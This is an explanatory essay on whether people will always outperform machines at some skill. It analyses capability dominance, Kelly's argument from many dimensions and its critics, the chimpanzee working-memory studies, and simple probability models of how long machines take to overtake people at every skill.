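# Whether Humans Keep Any Skill That Machines Cannot Match

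## What it means for machines to surpass people at everything

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems outperform every human at some tasks, such as chess, and do badly at others that most adults find easy. Philosophers, economists and AI researchers disagree about whether people will always be better than machines at something. One common argument that they will is that intelligence has many dimensions, and a machine would have to lead on all of them to surpass people at everything. The writer Kevin Kelly made a similar argument against the idea of superhuman AI. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel say people will probably keep outperforming machines in some respects for as long as human and artificial minds differ in architecture.

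The answer matters for work, because a skill that no machine can match seems to offer a secure living. It also matters for AI forecasts, some of which give dates for milestones close to "better at everything". The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives dates in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) for AI that matches or beats the best human experts at "virtually all cognitive tasks". Because of the word "virtually", AI could reach that milestone even if people kept a lead at one cognitive task forever.

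### Profiles and dominance

A *dimension* is one ability that a tester can measure separately, such as arithmetic, grasping objects or judging character. An agent's *capability profile* lists its level on each dimension under consideration. Here are three invented profiles, with scores out of ten.

| | Arithmetic | Grasping objects | Judging character |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person | 5 | 5 | 5 |
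| Jagged machine | 9 | 2 | 7 |
| Dominant machine | 9 | 6 | 7 |

One profile *dominates* another if it is at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. The dominant machine dominates the person. The jagged machine does not, because it scores 2 on grasping and the person scores 5, and the person does not dominate the jagged machine either. If the jagged machine were the only machine, grasping would be a *human lead*, a dimension on which people currently outperform every machine. A *permanent human lead* would be a single dimension on which people outperform every machine at all future dates. A table of present scores cannot establish that such a lead exists.

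The two machines differ in only one score. Both have uneven abilities across all three dimensions, but the dominant machine's weakest score is still above the person's.

People often want a single verdict, which requires weighting the skills. Suppose grasping counts for a share *w* of the total and the other two skills split the rest equally. The person scores 5 whatever *w* is, while the jagged machine scores 8 − 6*w*, which is higher than 5 as long as *w* is below one half. Whether the jagged machine is "smarter than a person" therefore depends on how much grasping matters. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that any such weighting is arbitrary because for every scoring model there is a rival, about as plausible, that gives a very different result. Their objection applies to rankings by total score but not to dominance, since the dominant machine scores at least 6 under any weights and the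 person never scores more than 5.

*Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, a web supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that people are far ahead of chimpanzees even though animal intelligence is not a single number. Being far ahead is a weaker relation than dominance, because chimpanzees still climb better than people.

A machine could score far above people on average and still lose to them at some tasks. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, use the Legg-Hutter score as their reference point. It averages an agent's performance over all computable tasks and gives simpler tasks more weight. Ismail (2022), in *Political economy of superhuman AI*, sets a standard much closer to requiring that a machine never do worse than people. To count as superhuman, a program that can play any two-player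 game with no hidden information must earn more than a human opponent in at least one game and less in none, over contests in which the two swap roles. Experts must also not judge its play below average in any game. This second condition matters in games where both players can gain, because a player can earn more than its opponent and still play badly.

*Jaggedness* is the unevenness of an AI system's abilities, which are far above people's on some dimensions and below them on others. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) cites a 2023 field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, in which AI improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and worsened it on others that looked similar. The experimenters called this pattern a "jagged technological frontier". A model may also be uneven within a single skill, answering one question correctly and then making a confident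 error on a nearly identical one. A single score per dimension averages over these errors, so a 7 for judging character could mean steady competence or excellent judgment with occasional failures.

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, divided cognition into ten components worth ten points each and found that the abilities of GPT-5, now an old OpenAI model, were uneven. It got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for long-term memory storage (the capacity to keep learning new information). Its total was 57 points. These scores are out of date, but they show that a total can hide a zero in one component.

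### Which machines, which people, which tasks, at what cost

The meaning of "surpass humans at everything" depends on which machines, people and tasks are being compared, and on whether cost counts.

Surpassing people at everything may require one machine that is better at every skill, or only that some machine is better at each skill. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces a table, proposed by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind in 2023, that places Stockfish, a chess program, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, at the top level of performance but classes both as narrow. In a hypothetical case, a calculator scores 9 at arithmetic, a robot hand scores 6 at grasping and an interviewing program scores 7 at judging character, and each scores 0 at everything else. If people score above 0 but below these machines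 at each of the three skills, no single machine surpasses them at all three, but people no longer lead at any.

Whether people will always be best at something therefore depends on what machines can do as a class. But an employer who wants to replace someone whose job mixes all three skills must also get the machines to work together. How much that differs from having one machine depends partly on what counts as one machine. Genewein and colleagues allow a single superintelligence to consist of millions of instances running in parallel, and Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, recommend testing a system as a whole, with any built-in tools.

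The choice of people to compare machines with matters at least as much. Hendrycks and colleagues define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as matching a well-educated adult, and they expressly exclude the combined knowledge and skill of all such adults. Burnell and colleagues propose testing AI systems on ten mental faculties against a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, and recording what percentage of the sample each system beats on each faculty. A system could then beat the median on all ten, or the 99th percentile, or the best score in the sample. They are wary of using the best score because the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to estimate, and they note that no practical sample is likely to contain the full range of human ability. Morris and colleagues set the middle levels of their scheme at the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults,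 and reserve the top level for systems that outperform everyone. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguishes three grades: a machine as intelligent as an average human, one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He grants that these grades assume a measure of intelligence that applies across different systems.

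Suppose a surgeon who scores 8 at grasping is added to the table. The dominant machine still dominates the average person, but people again have a lead, in grasping. Machines take longer to meet a stricter human standard, and the strictest standards describe no individual person. *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, published by Keep the Future Human, a website that argues against building such systems, observes that no human has expert ability at essentially all cognitive tasks and that only large collections of top experts do. Genewein and colleagues go further and require a superintelligence to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem.

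*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human level" has no fixed reference point, since people differ in schooling, culture and access to tools. Better tools let people do more, which raises the human standard. In the extreme case, people could meet any standard by building a superintelligence and handing it the task. Genewein and colleagues rule this out by restricting their imaginary experts to the technology of 2010. A fair test of whether people keep a lead needs a similar restriction, because otherwise a machine's abilities would count as those of the person using it.

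Many definitions cover only mental tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has used AGI to mean AI that automates the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level, including projects that last months, so a system with no hands could qualify. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out motor skill and touch because they want to measure the mind and not its sensors and limbs. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Morris and colleagues held that physical abilities make a system more general but are not required. However, the line between mental and physical tasks is not clear. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that five-finger grasping takes intelligence, and Burnell and colleagues list the control of a body or a robot under one of their ten cognitive faculties. Someone who asks whether people will always be better at *something* has no reason to exclude physical skills, so the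 wider definition suits the question, and it is also harder for machines to meet.

Finally, a machine can do a task better than people and still cost too much to use. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), lists the forms of superiority he distinguished. An intellect may do what a person does but faster, it may consist of many smaller intellects working together, or it may do things that people cannot do in practice. Extra speed and extra copies both require hardware, which costs money. The economist Daniel Susskind gives the example of laundry-folding robots, which are more productive than people but so much more expensive than a human cleaner that using them makes no economic sense.

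Such price gaps can close. Genewein and colleagues estimate, conservatively in their view, that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a system that did a worker's job equally well for a thousand times the wage would cost the same as the worker after about five years. The *crossing time*, the date at which machines first exceed people on a dimension, would come about five years later if cost is counted than if only quality is. The estimate applies to computing, not robot arms, and the researchers warn that more advanced systems may need much more computation.

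### Three definitions of complete superiority

The oldest of the well-known definitions comes from the statistician I. J. Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). His ultraintelligent machine can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The definition covers every intellectual activity but leaves out physical skill and cost, and it compares the machine with individuals, not teams. In his best-known argument, Good reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than itself, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. That argument seems to require only that the machine surpass people at designing machines, even if it lagged behind them at writing poetry.

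Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote Bostrom's 2014 definition of superintelligence as a mind that far outstrips "the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". This definition also leaves out the physical world and cost. It doesn't specify which "humans" are the comparison, although Bostrom's earlier essay, *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, used the best human brains as the standard and included scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among the fields. Because the definition requires superiority in only "virtually all" domains, a superintelligence could exist while people kept a lead in some domain, even permanently, and proving that such a lead exists would not refute Bostrom.

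Forecasters have kept Bostrom's exception. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D*, an essay on an AI safety forum, defines a milestone at which AI systems "strictly dominate" top human experts in virtually all cognitive tasks. This definition allows for a few exceptions, and whether people keep *any* unmatched skill depends on them.

Susskind's definition is the one that fits the labour market. By AGI he means machines that can perform all economically useful tasks more productively than human beings. He does not qualify "all" with "virtually", and he includes physical work if someone finds it worth paying for. Because he refers to machines in the plural, a collection of specialised machines would qualify. His definition excludes abilities with no economic use. It also ignores price, so a more productive machine may still be the more expensive way to do a job. A disembodied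 system might satisfy Good's and Bostrom's definitions but fail Susskind's because it could not lay a brick, while a collection of specialised machines might satisfy Susskind's even if Good would not have called any one of them ultraintelligent.

### Being unmatched and being employed

Susskind's definition concerns *absolute advantage*, the economists' term for producing more per hour at a task than another producer does. Machines would meet the definition if they had this advantage over people in every economically useful task.

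A producer has a *comparative advantage* in a task if it gives up less of other things to do it than another producer would. Because this compares what each producer gives up rather than how much each produces, a producer that is slower at everything can still have a comparative advantage in something.

People who hope for a skill that machines cannot match usually hope for paid work as well, but a person can have either without the other. The best living player of a forgotten board game may play better than any machine and earn nothing from it. In Susskind's example, a robot folds laundry more productively than a cleaner, but the cleaner has the job because the robot costs too much. An unmatched skill also does not guarantee a good wage, because the people who have it compete with one another. If machines fell short of people only at grasping objects, almost every adult could apply for the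 jobs that required it.

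## The argument from many dimensions and whether it holds

Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired* magazine, gave the argument from many dimensions its best-known form in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, a 2017 essay on his website, The Technium. Kelly denies that intelligence is the ladder people often picture, with small animals on the low rungs, people higher up and future machines higher still. If it were, biologists could rank an octopus, a horse and a parrot by intelligence, and he knows of no evidence for such a ranking. Biologists instead have separate measures for separate types of cognition. A squirrel, he writes, can remember the exact location of several thousand acorns for years. People cannot come close, although squirrels are dim in other ways.

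Kelly expects machines to follow the same pattern. Calculators already beat people at arithmetic, and a search engine can store every word on billions of web pages, but people still do many things better than either. He predicts that future systems will exceed people on many dimensions but that "no one entity will do all we do better".

Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue more carefully for a similar view. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are so many possible goals and environments that every agent is narrow in some respects. People cannot sense electric fields in water, and almost all their plans would fail in the deep sea. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI a "strange intelligence" because it combines superhuman abilities with errors that few people would make. One of their main examples is image-labeling programs. Researchers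 can make a program name the wrong object by altering a picture too slightly for people to notice, apparently because the program responds to features that people do not see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect people to keep some strengths because systems that work differently fail in different situations. They do not think the odd errors prove that AI is unintelligent, since optical illusions fool people too.

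*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) describes a more radical view, which it calls intelligence pluralism. Pluralists hold that intelligence consists of many capacities with no common measure, each tied to the environment in which it developed. A desert ant finds its way home by tracking how far and in which direction it has walked. That works on featureless ground but would work badly in a forest, where landmarks are a better guide. Clark's nutcracker, a bird that stores seeds in thousands of places, has an extraordinary memory for locations, while other birds navigate by different means. A strict pluralist considers it a category error to rank the ant against the bird.

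This doesn't help someone who hopes that people will stay ahead of machines, because being ahead is a comparison. If nobody can compare minds of different kinds, then "people will always be better than machines at something" is as meaningless as "machines will be better than people at everything". Kelly makes such a comparison when he says that squirrels exceed people at one type of memory. His argument therefore depends on the milder position in the middle of Oldenburg and colleagues' scale, which allows comparisons one task at a time.

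### The missing premise

With that settled, the argument runs as follows.

1. Intelligence has many dimensions, and an agent can be high on one and low on another.
2. Minds that work in different ways have different capability profiles.
3. Machines work differently from people and always will.
4. Therefore the profiles of machines and people will always differ.
5. Therefore people will always be better than machines at something.

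The first three statements support the fourth, though the third is open to doubt because someone might one day build a machine that closely copies the brain. The fifth does not follow from the fourth, because two profiles can differ while one is higher on every dimension. In the previous section's invented table, both machines' profiles differ from the person's, but the person outscores only the jagged machine, and only in grasping. Both comparisons use three dimensions, so the number of dimensions cannot determine whether the person keeps a lead. Even with three thousand dimensions, the person would have no lead if they scored 5 on every one and the machine scored 6.

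If there were only one dimension, whichever of two agents scored higher would be better at everything. With two or more dimensions, each agent may lead on something, but the argument works only if each must.

Kelly's argument still needs the premise that no machine or collection of machines will ever match people on every dimension at once. That premise is almost the conclusion itself, so it needs independent support. To support it, Kelly claims that engineering trade-offs prevent any design from being best at everything and that humanlike thought requires something close to living brain tissue. Either claim might be true, but neither follows from intelligence having many dimensions. A longer list of skills might also make it less likely that machines will match people on all of them, depending on how closely the skills improve together.

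Kelly's animals might still suggest that people will beat machines at something. If every species beats people at some mental task, perhaps every kind of mind has some advantage over every other. But squirrels evolved to find acorns, not to match people at human tasks, whereas AI companies train their systems on human tasks and look for the ones on which the systems still fail. A specialised strength also offers little protection against machines. Squirrels remember where they buried acorns better than people do, but an ordinary phone can store the coordinates of several thousand without error.

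A second difficulty, which Kelly partly concedes, is that his prediction is about any "one entity", not machines as a group. He compares it with the history of physical work. He writes that after 200 years of industry, machines as a class can beat an individual's physical achievements, such as running speed, weightlifting and precise cutting, but no one machine beats an average person at everything. If thinking goes the same way, his prediction could come true even if people were no longer best at anything, as with the calculator, robot hand and interviewing program in the previous section.

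Chilson and Schwitzgebel's version is harder to dismiss because they claim only that a human lead is likely. They are surely right that different machinery produces different errors. Whether those errors amount to a human lead depends on how finely one divides skills. Suppose a program and a person each label 10,000 photographs. The program gets 20 wrong, the person gets 300 wrong, and they never mislabel the same one. If labelling photographs is one dimension, the program leads with 9,980 correct labels to the person's 9,700. If each photograph is a separate dimension, the person leads on 20 dimensions and the program on 300. Chilson and Schwitzgebel hold that any list of goals and environments is arbitrary, so on their view neither way of counting is the correct one. People can nearly always find a human lead by dividing skills finely enough, but few would care about a lead on 20 photographs.

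### Baseball players and very large machines

Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, answered Kelly with a real case of dominance in *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a 2017 post on the blog of the university's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP). Playing center field in baseball takes running, throwing, telling balls from strikes, hitting accurately and hitting with power. Every major league center fielder is far better than Felten at all of these, so each is a better center fielder than he is, even though the job has many dimensions. Felten says Kelly was wrong to conclude that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. He adds that superintelligence could exist even if all five claims in Kelly's essay were true, because a superintelligent machine only has to outperform people, which it could do without thinking like them or being unlimited.

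A commenter on the post objected that everyone knows the component skills of center field, but nobody knows the components of intelligence as clearly. The choice of skills matters, because adding "writing computer programs" to the five baseball skills would presumably restore Felten's lead over most center fielders on at least one skill. His example therefore shows that one person can dominate another on a short list of skills that athletes train together, but leaves open whether dominance is possible across everything people do. If machine intelligence continues to have many dimensions, Felten expects machines to pass people gradually, on more and more of them.

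On April Fools' Day 2017, Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues released *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, a mock paper with seven arguments that no machine can ever be larger than a person. One of them closely matches Kelly's reasoning. They argue that "human-level largeness" could refer to height, volume, weight or something more complex, such as the logarithm of girth multiplied by the square of height. There are infinitely many such measures, and people who predict supersized machines never say which one they mean. The researchers conclude that any future machine will surely be larger than people on some measures and smaller on others. In a footnote they grant that lamp posts already exceed human size "in narrow dimensions", but say the predictions concern a more general notion of largeness.

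The joke works because anyone can see that its conclusion is false. A cargo ship is longer, wider, taller and heavier than any person, so it is larger, even though size has many dimensions and nobody has agreed on how to combine them. Since the reasoning leads from true premises to a false conclusion about size, it is invalid, and so is the same reasoning about intelligence. The ship example also counts against the claim that "smarter than humans" is meaningless, because a ship can be clearly larger than a person even if it is unclear whether a lamp post is.

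A defender of Kelly can reply that size is a special case, because measures of size tend to rise together for geometric reasons. Doubling an object's length, width and height multiplies its volume by eight, and its weight too if the material is the same. Shipbuilders do not have to solve separate problems to make a ship long and to make it heavy. Skills may be less closely connected. A program that improves at chess gets no better at picking up a cup, so engineers might have to overtake people one skill at a time, with no guarantee of ever finishing.

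The psychologist Steven Pinker made an objection of this kind in 2022, in an exchange that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson published on his blog as *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*. Pinker compares superintelligence to Superman's powers. Anyone can put flight, X-ray vision, super-speed and cold breath on a list, and engineers have built machines that fly and machines that see X-rays, but no single physiology gives rise to the whole list. People who talk of surpassing humans at "everything", he says, forget how hard even one of the tasks can be. His example was driving, which has a simple goal and had attracted enormous investment, and which he thought was still years if not decades away from automation. (Waymo now carries paying passengers without a human driver in several American cities.)

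Aaronson answered with an imaginary nineteenth-century sceptic who hears about a device for talking to friends, playing music, keeping a calendar, ordering food and doing difficult calculations, and asks why anyone would expect one invention to do all these unrelated things. The sceptic would have been right to warn engineers how much work lay ahead, but wrong to conclude that no such device could exist, because programmable computers turned out to do all of these things. Aaronson also doubts that human abilities are near any physical limit. Our ancestors did not need algebraic number theory to survive, and the width of the birth canal, the need to move about and a limited energy supply all restricted the size of the brain.

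Pinker's objection weakens the analogy with size but does not repair Kelly's inference. If skills are largely independent, machines may take a very long time to surpass people at all of them, and anyone who expects this to happen has to explain what would make machines better at so many separate skills. But it does not follow from independence that there is any particular skill machines cannot match.

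Another of the seven mock arguments applies to the hope that people working with machines will always outdo machines alone. Garfinkel and colleagues observe that no machine could ever be larger than the same machine and a human together. Adding a person never reduces the total size, but it may reduce the team's skill if the person overrules a better player's moves.

### A lead that moves from skill to skill

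Suppose that Kelly's conclusion is true anyway, and people will always be better than machines at something. The sentence has two readings, which differ only in the order of the words:

- At every date, people lead at some skill.
- At some one skill, people lead at every date.

The same ambiguity occurs in ordinary speech. Somebody in a large office is off sick every day, but it need not be the same person each time. Let H(*s*, *t*) mean that people outperform every machine at skill *s* on date *t*. Then ∀*t* ∃*s* H(*s*, *t*) means that for every date there is some skill at which people lead, while ∃*s* ∀*t* H(*s*, *t*) means that there is one skill at which people lead on every date, which is a permanent human lead. The second statement implies the first, but the first does not imply the second, as an invented history of fruit farming illustrates.

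| Who is better at it? | 2030 | 2040 | 2050 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Picking soft fruit | People | Machines | Machines |
| Repairing fruit-picking robots | Nobody does it yet | People | Machines |
| Settling disputes over robot repairs | Nobody does it yet | Nobody does it yet | People |

People lead at some skill on each of the three dates: first picking fruit, then repairing the robots that pick it, then settling disputes about the repairs. But they don't lead at any single skill in the table on all three dates, and if the table extended to 2060, machines might lead at settling disputes too.

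The example depends on new skills appearing. If the list of skills is instead fixed and finite, and machines stay ahead at a skill once they pull ahead, then people can always lead at something only if they lead at some skill permanently. Otherwise machines will eventually overtake them at the last remaining skill, and people will lead at nothing from then on. Human leads can therefore come and go forever, with none lasting, only if new skills never stop appearing or people repeatedly retake skills from machines.

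Which reading is correct matters to a twenty-year-old choosing a career. She could train once and rely on that skill if the human lead were permanent, but if the lead moved from skill to skill, she would have to retrain whenever machines caught up. She might have no talent for the next skill, or it might be one at which only a few hundred people can beat the machines.

Neither Kelly nor Chilson and Schwitzgebel give a reason to expect a permanent human advantage. Kelly names no skill that will stay out of machines' reach. Chilson and Schwitzgebel write that people will have strengths where they "continue to outperform machines", which suggests lasting ones, but we can't infer from a difference in architecture which strengths those would be. AI architectures also change. If each new design had its own weaknesses, people might always do better at some task, though that task might change every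 few years.

### Whether one remaining lead would matter

If people permanently kept a lead in just one skill, machines would never be better than people at everything. Several writers argue that this lead would have few other consequences.

*Doesn't intelligence consist of multiple skills?* is a web supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation that warns of extinction from AI. It gives the example of two siblings, one better at composing classical music and the other at writing novels. Neither is obviously smarter. But if one were better at two thousand things and the other at only one, it would seem "a little silly" to insist that they were equally smart.

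Counting skills is a weak basis for this verdict. The count depends on how finely one divides the skills, as with the photographs, and it ignores what they are worth. A heart patient needs someone who can perform heart surgery more than someone who can do two thousand card tricks. The supplement has a better reason. It is about what AI will do to the world, which depends on whether machines surpass people at skills "of immense practical importance". A human lead in some other skill would not change the outcome.

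Daniel Reeves makes the same point with chimpanzees in *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?*, a 2025 post in his newsletter, AGI Friday. A week earlier, he had argued that the whole human range, from village idiot to genius, is a narrow band among possible intelligences, and that AI might jump across it before anyone noticed. Some readers objected that intelligence can't be measured on a single line. Reeves first answers with the supersized machines, and defines AGI as the point at which people can no longer identify any way in which AI is less capable than they are. He then admits that an adult human isn't smarter than a chimpanzee in literally every way, but decides that his argument never required superiority in every way. People can irrigate deserts, eradicate diseases and drive a car on the Moon. He argues that chimpanzees may be smarter in very specific ways, but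 that at some point, perhaps a vague one, "that stops mattering", and chimpanzees survive because people let them.

Reeves had worked out the post in discussion with the philosopher Kenny Easwaran, who began as his opponent and ended up largely agreeing. Easwaran describes their remaining disagreement in a comment below the post. He thinks that AI systems, however skilled they become, will still do some things that look incredibly dumb and are in fact bad for them. In his view, systems with enough control over their work will learn to avoid their weaknesses, much as people switch on the light before entering a dark room, but a system that attempts something really big is bound to run into tasks it does very badly. Easwaran does not conclude that humanity is safe, but he expects an AI catastrophe, if one comes, to look weirder than the usual picture of a machine that smoothly solves every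 problem.

His prediction is plausible, but it doesn't show that people will keep a lead, for two reasons. First, people might do just as badly at the tasks where a machine is weak. Second, people would lead all machines only at a task where every machine is weak, and Easwaran says that different systems are likely to have different weaknesses. If one program can do what another can't, machines as a class can do both programs' tasks, provided that something reliably sends each task to the right program.

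The chimpanzee comparison is persuasive about power, because the few things chimpanzees do better than humans have given them no say over their forests. It is much weaker as an argument about wages, because chimpanzees have nothing to sell to people, whereas someone with the one skill that machines lacked could charge for it if others needed it.

### The chimpanzee who remembered numbers

The best-known example of a mental skill at which chimpanzees beat people is a poor one. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, used it against Kelly in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019). Russell says a machine could exceed people on all the relevant dimensions, but that Kelly can be refuted without assuming this. Chimpanzees, he says, probably have better short-term memory than people, even for sequences of digits.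 By Kelly's reasoning, people would then not be smarter than chimpanzees, which is "cold comfort" to a species that survives only because people allow it.

The evidence for this goes back to experiments in Japan, which Inoue and Matsuzawa described in *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees* (2007). They taught chimpanzees to touch the numerals 1 to 9 in order on a screen. In the crucial test, five numerals appeared in scattered positions for 650, 430 or 210 milliseconds before white squares covered them, and the subject had to touch the squares in the order of the hidden numerals. The shortest time is too brief for the eyes to move around the screen. Nine university students did worse as the time got shorter. Ayumu, a young male chimpanzee, did about equally well at all three times and clearly beat the students at the two shorter ones.

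Even on these figures, the finding applied more to Ayumu than to chimpanzees in general. He had been the best of the six animals in earlier tasks, and only he and his mother, Ai, were compared with people. Ai scored below the human average. The chimpanzees also had more practice, with long training on similar tasks followed by ten sessions of 50 trials each, while each student did a single session.

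Silberberg and Kearns (2009), in *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, tested whether practice explained the gap. Ayumu's accuracy at 210 milliseconds was about 79 per cent, and two people who practised the task matched it. In a later experiment, two university students scored 90 per cent after training, against 80 per cent for Ayumu, according to Read, Manrique and Walker (2022) in *On the working memory of humans and great apes*. Two subjects are too few to show how well an average person would do with practice, but they are enough to refute the claim that people cannot do what Ayumu did.

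Read and colleagues also doubt that the task measures working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind while using it. Inoue and Matsuzawa themselves likened Ayumu's ability to eidetic imagery, a kind of photographic recall. Read and colleagues regard this as different from working memory. They estimate from other experiments, including nut-cracking, card-matching and choosing tools, that chimpanzees can hold two items in working memory, give or take one. For people they use the traditional figure of seven, give or take two.

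The original claim still spread widely. The blogger Jason Collins wrote a post called "Chimps 1, Humans 0" after watching videos of Ayumu. He later corrected himself in *Humans 1, Chimps 0*. Russell's article appeared ten years after the first test with practised people.

The correction removes Russell's example but does not help Kelly's argument. Kelly's picture of the animal kingdom suggests that each species exceeds the others at some mental skill. If chimpanzees had no such advantage over practised people, humans and chimpanzees would be a natural example of one kind of mind dominating another, even though both have many dimensions. One failed example cannot establish that, because chimpanzees may still be better at some mental task that psychologists have not tried.

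## How soon machines could lead on every dimension

A longer list of skills can raise the odds that people keep a lead in at least one, though it cannot guarantee that they will. Suppose machines have a 99 per cent chance of leading people at any given skill on some future date, and that the skills are independent, so the result for one carries no information about the others. The chance that machines lead at both of two skills is then 0.99 × 0.99, and the chance that they lead at all *n* skills is 0.99ⁿ. More generally, if the chance at each skill is *p*, the chance that machines lead at all *n* is *p*ⁿ.

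| Number of skills | Chance that machines lead at all of them, if the skills are independent | The same chance, if the skills move together perfectly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 0.99 |

If machines had a 99% chance of leading at each of a thousand independent skills, people would still lead at ten on average. This is the strongest case for hoping that people will keep a lead somewhere because there are so many skills.

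The right-hand column shows how much the result depends on assuming that the skills are independent. If a single breakthrough would put machines ahead at every skill, and nothing else would put them ahead at any, the chance that they lead on all of them is 0.99 however many skills there are. Someone who thinks the two columns are equally likely to be right should put the chance for a thousand skills at about one half, almost all of it from the right-hand column. Learning more about which column is closer to the truth would change that estimate far more than adding another thousand skills.

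As with the photographs, the value of *n* also depends on how finely one divides skills. Splitting arithmetic into sums with odd answers and sums with even answers raises *n* by one but gives people no new chance to lead. In the formula, *n* should count only skills whose outcomes are independent, and there could be far fewer of these than there are abilities on any list of human skills.

### Waiting for the last crossing

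A probability for a single date does not show the order in which machines overtake people. Let *T*₁ be the time when machines overtake people at the first skill on the list, *T*₂ the time for the second, and so on. If the list is fixed and machines keep each lead they gain, people lose their last lead at the latest of these times, max(*T*₁, …, *T*ₙ).

To see how that maximum grows with *n*, suppose the crossing times are independent and each follows an exponential distribution with a mean of five years. In an exponential distribution, a skill that machines have not yet overtaken always has the same chance of falling in the next month (here about 1.7 per cent), however long it has held out. With *n* skills left, the first one falls after 5/*n* years on average. The next takes another 5/(*n* − 1) years, because one fewer skill is at risk, and the last one takes five years by itself. The expected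 time until people lose their final lead is therefore

5 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*) years.

Mathematicians call the sum in brackets the *n*th harmonic number, *H*ₙ.

| Number of skills | Expected years until the last human lead ends |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 5 |
| 10 | 15 |
| 100 | 26 |
| 1,000 | 37 |
| 1,000,000 | 72 |

Harmonic numbers grow very slowly, so each tenfold increase in the number of skills adds only about eleven and a half years to the expected wait. For a million skills, the wait would be roughly one human lifetime. Adding more skills delays the point when machines lead on all of them but does not prevent it, because the largest of finitely many finite times is finite. If the crossing times were perfectly correlated, the expected wait would be five years for any number of skills.

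In this model, machines would overtake people at ninety of a hundred skills in about eleven years, then need about fifteen more for the last ten. Those ten last longer only by chance, because in any set of random waiting times a few are much longer than the rest.

Real skills surely differ in difficulty, and one hard skill can matter more than hundreds of ordinary ones. If machines take an average of five years to overtake people on each of ninety-nine skills and an average of a hundred years on one more, the expected wait until they lead on all hundred is about 103 years. Identifying the hardest skill is therefore more useful than counting skills for estimating when people will lose their last lead.

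### When breadth makes a permanent lead likely

So far every skill was certain to fall in the end. Now give each skill an independent chance *q* that machines never overtake people at it. All *n* skills fall with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one survives forever is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

With *q* at one per cent, that probability is 0.63 for a hundred skills and 0.99996 for a thousand. The arithmetic is the same as in the first table, with "never" in place of "not yet". Kelly's argument requires this calculation, which also yields the stronger of the two readings of his conclusion, a permanent human lead.

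Two conditions have to hold. The first is that *q* exceeds zero. If *q* is zero, the formula gives zero however many skills there are, and a large number of skills is no reason to think *q* is higher. That reason would have to come from elsewhere, such as a proof that no computer can perform some task, or customers who will always insist on a human.

The other condition, independence, looks doubtful because the usual reasons for "never" cover many skills at once. Kelly's own claim, for example, is that humanlike thought needs something close to living brain tissue. Suppose he has a one per cent chance of being right, and forty skills require humanlike thought. Forty independent chances of one per cent would give people a 33 per cent chance of keeping at least one permanent lead. But all forty skills depend on the same claim, so people keep all forty leads or none, and their chance is one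 per cent. Someone who feels slightly unsure about each of a hundred skills may be counting the same doubt a hundred times.

People who disagree about whether humans will always lead at something can therefore agree that intelligence has many dimensions. They disagree about *q* and about how closely the dimensions are linked. Test scores give no direct evidence about *q*, since no score can show that something will never happen, but they do give evidence about the links.

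### How closely AI skills move together

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed a single underlying ability to explain it. Researchers now run the same analysis on AI. They make a table of scores with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark (a standard set of test questions), then find the weighted sum of the columns that accounts for the most variation between models. If this *first component* accounted for all the variation, one number per model would be enough to reproduce every score. If twelve benchmarks were unrelated, it would account for little more than a twelfth.

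Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, examined 591 language models on 12 tests of reasoning, knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics. Models that did well on one test tended to do well on the others. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reports that a general factor accounted for about 66 per cent of the variation, compared with the usual 40 to 60 per cent for human test-takers. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, also found a general factor in the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks.

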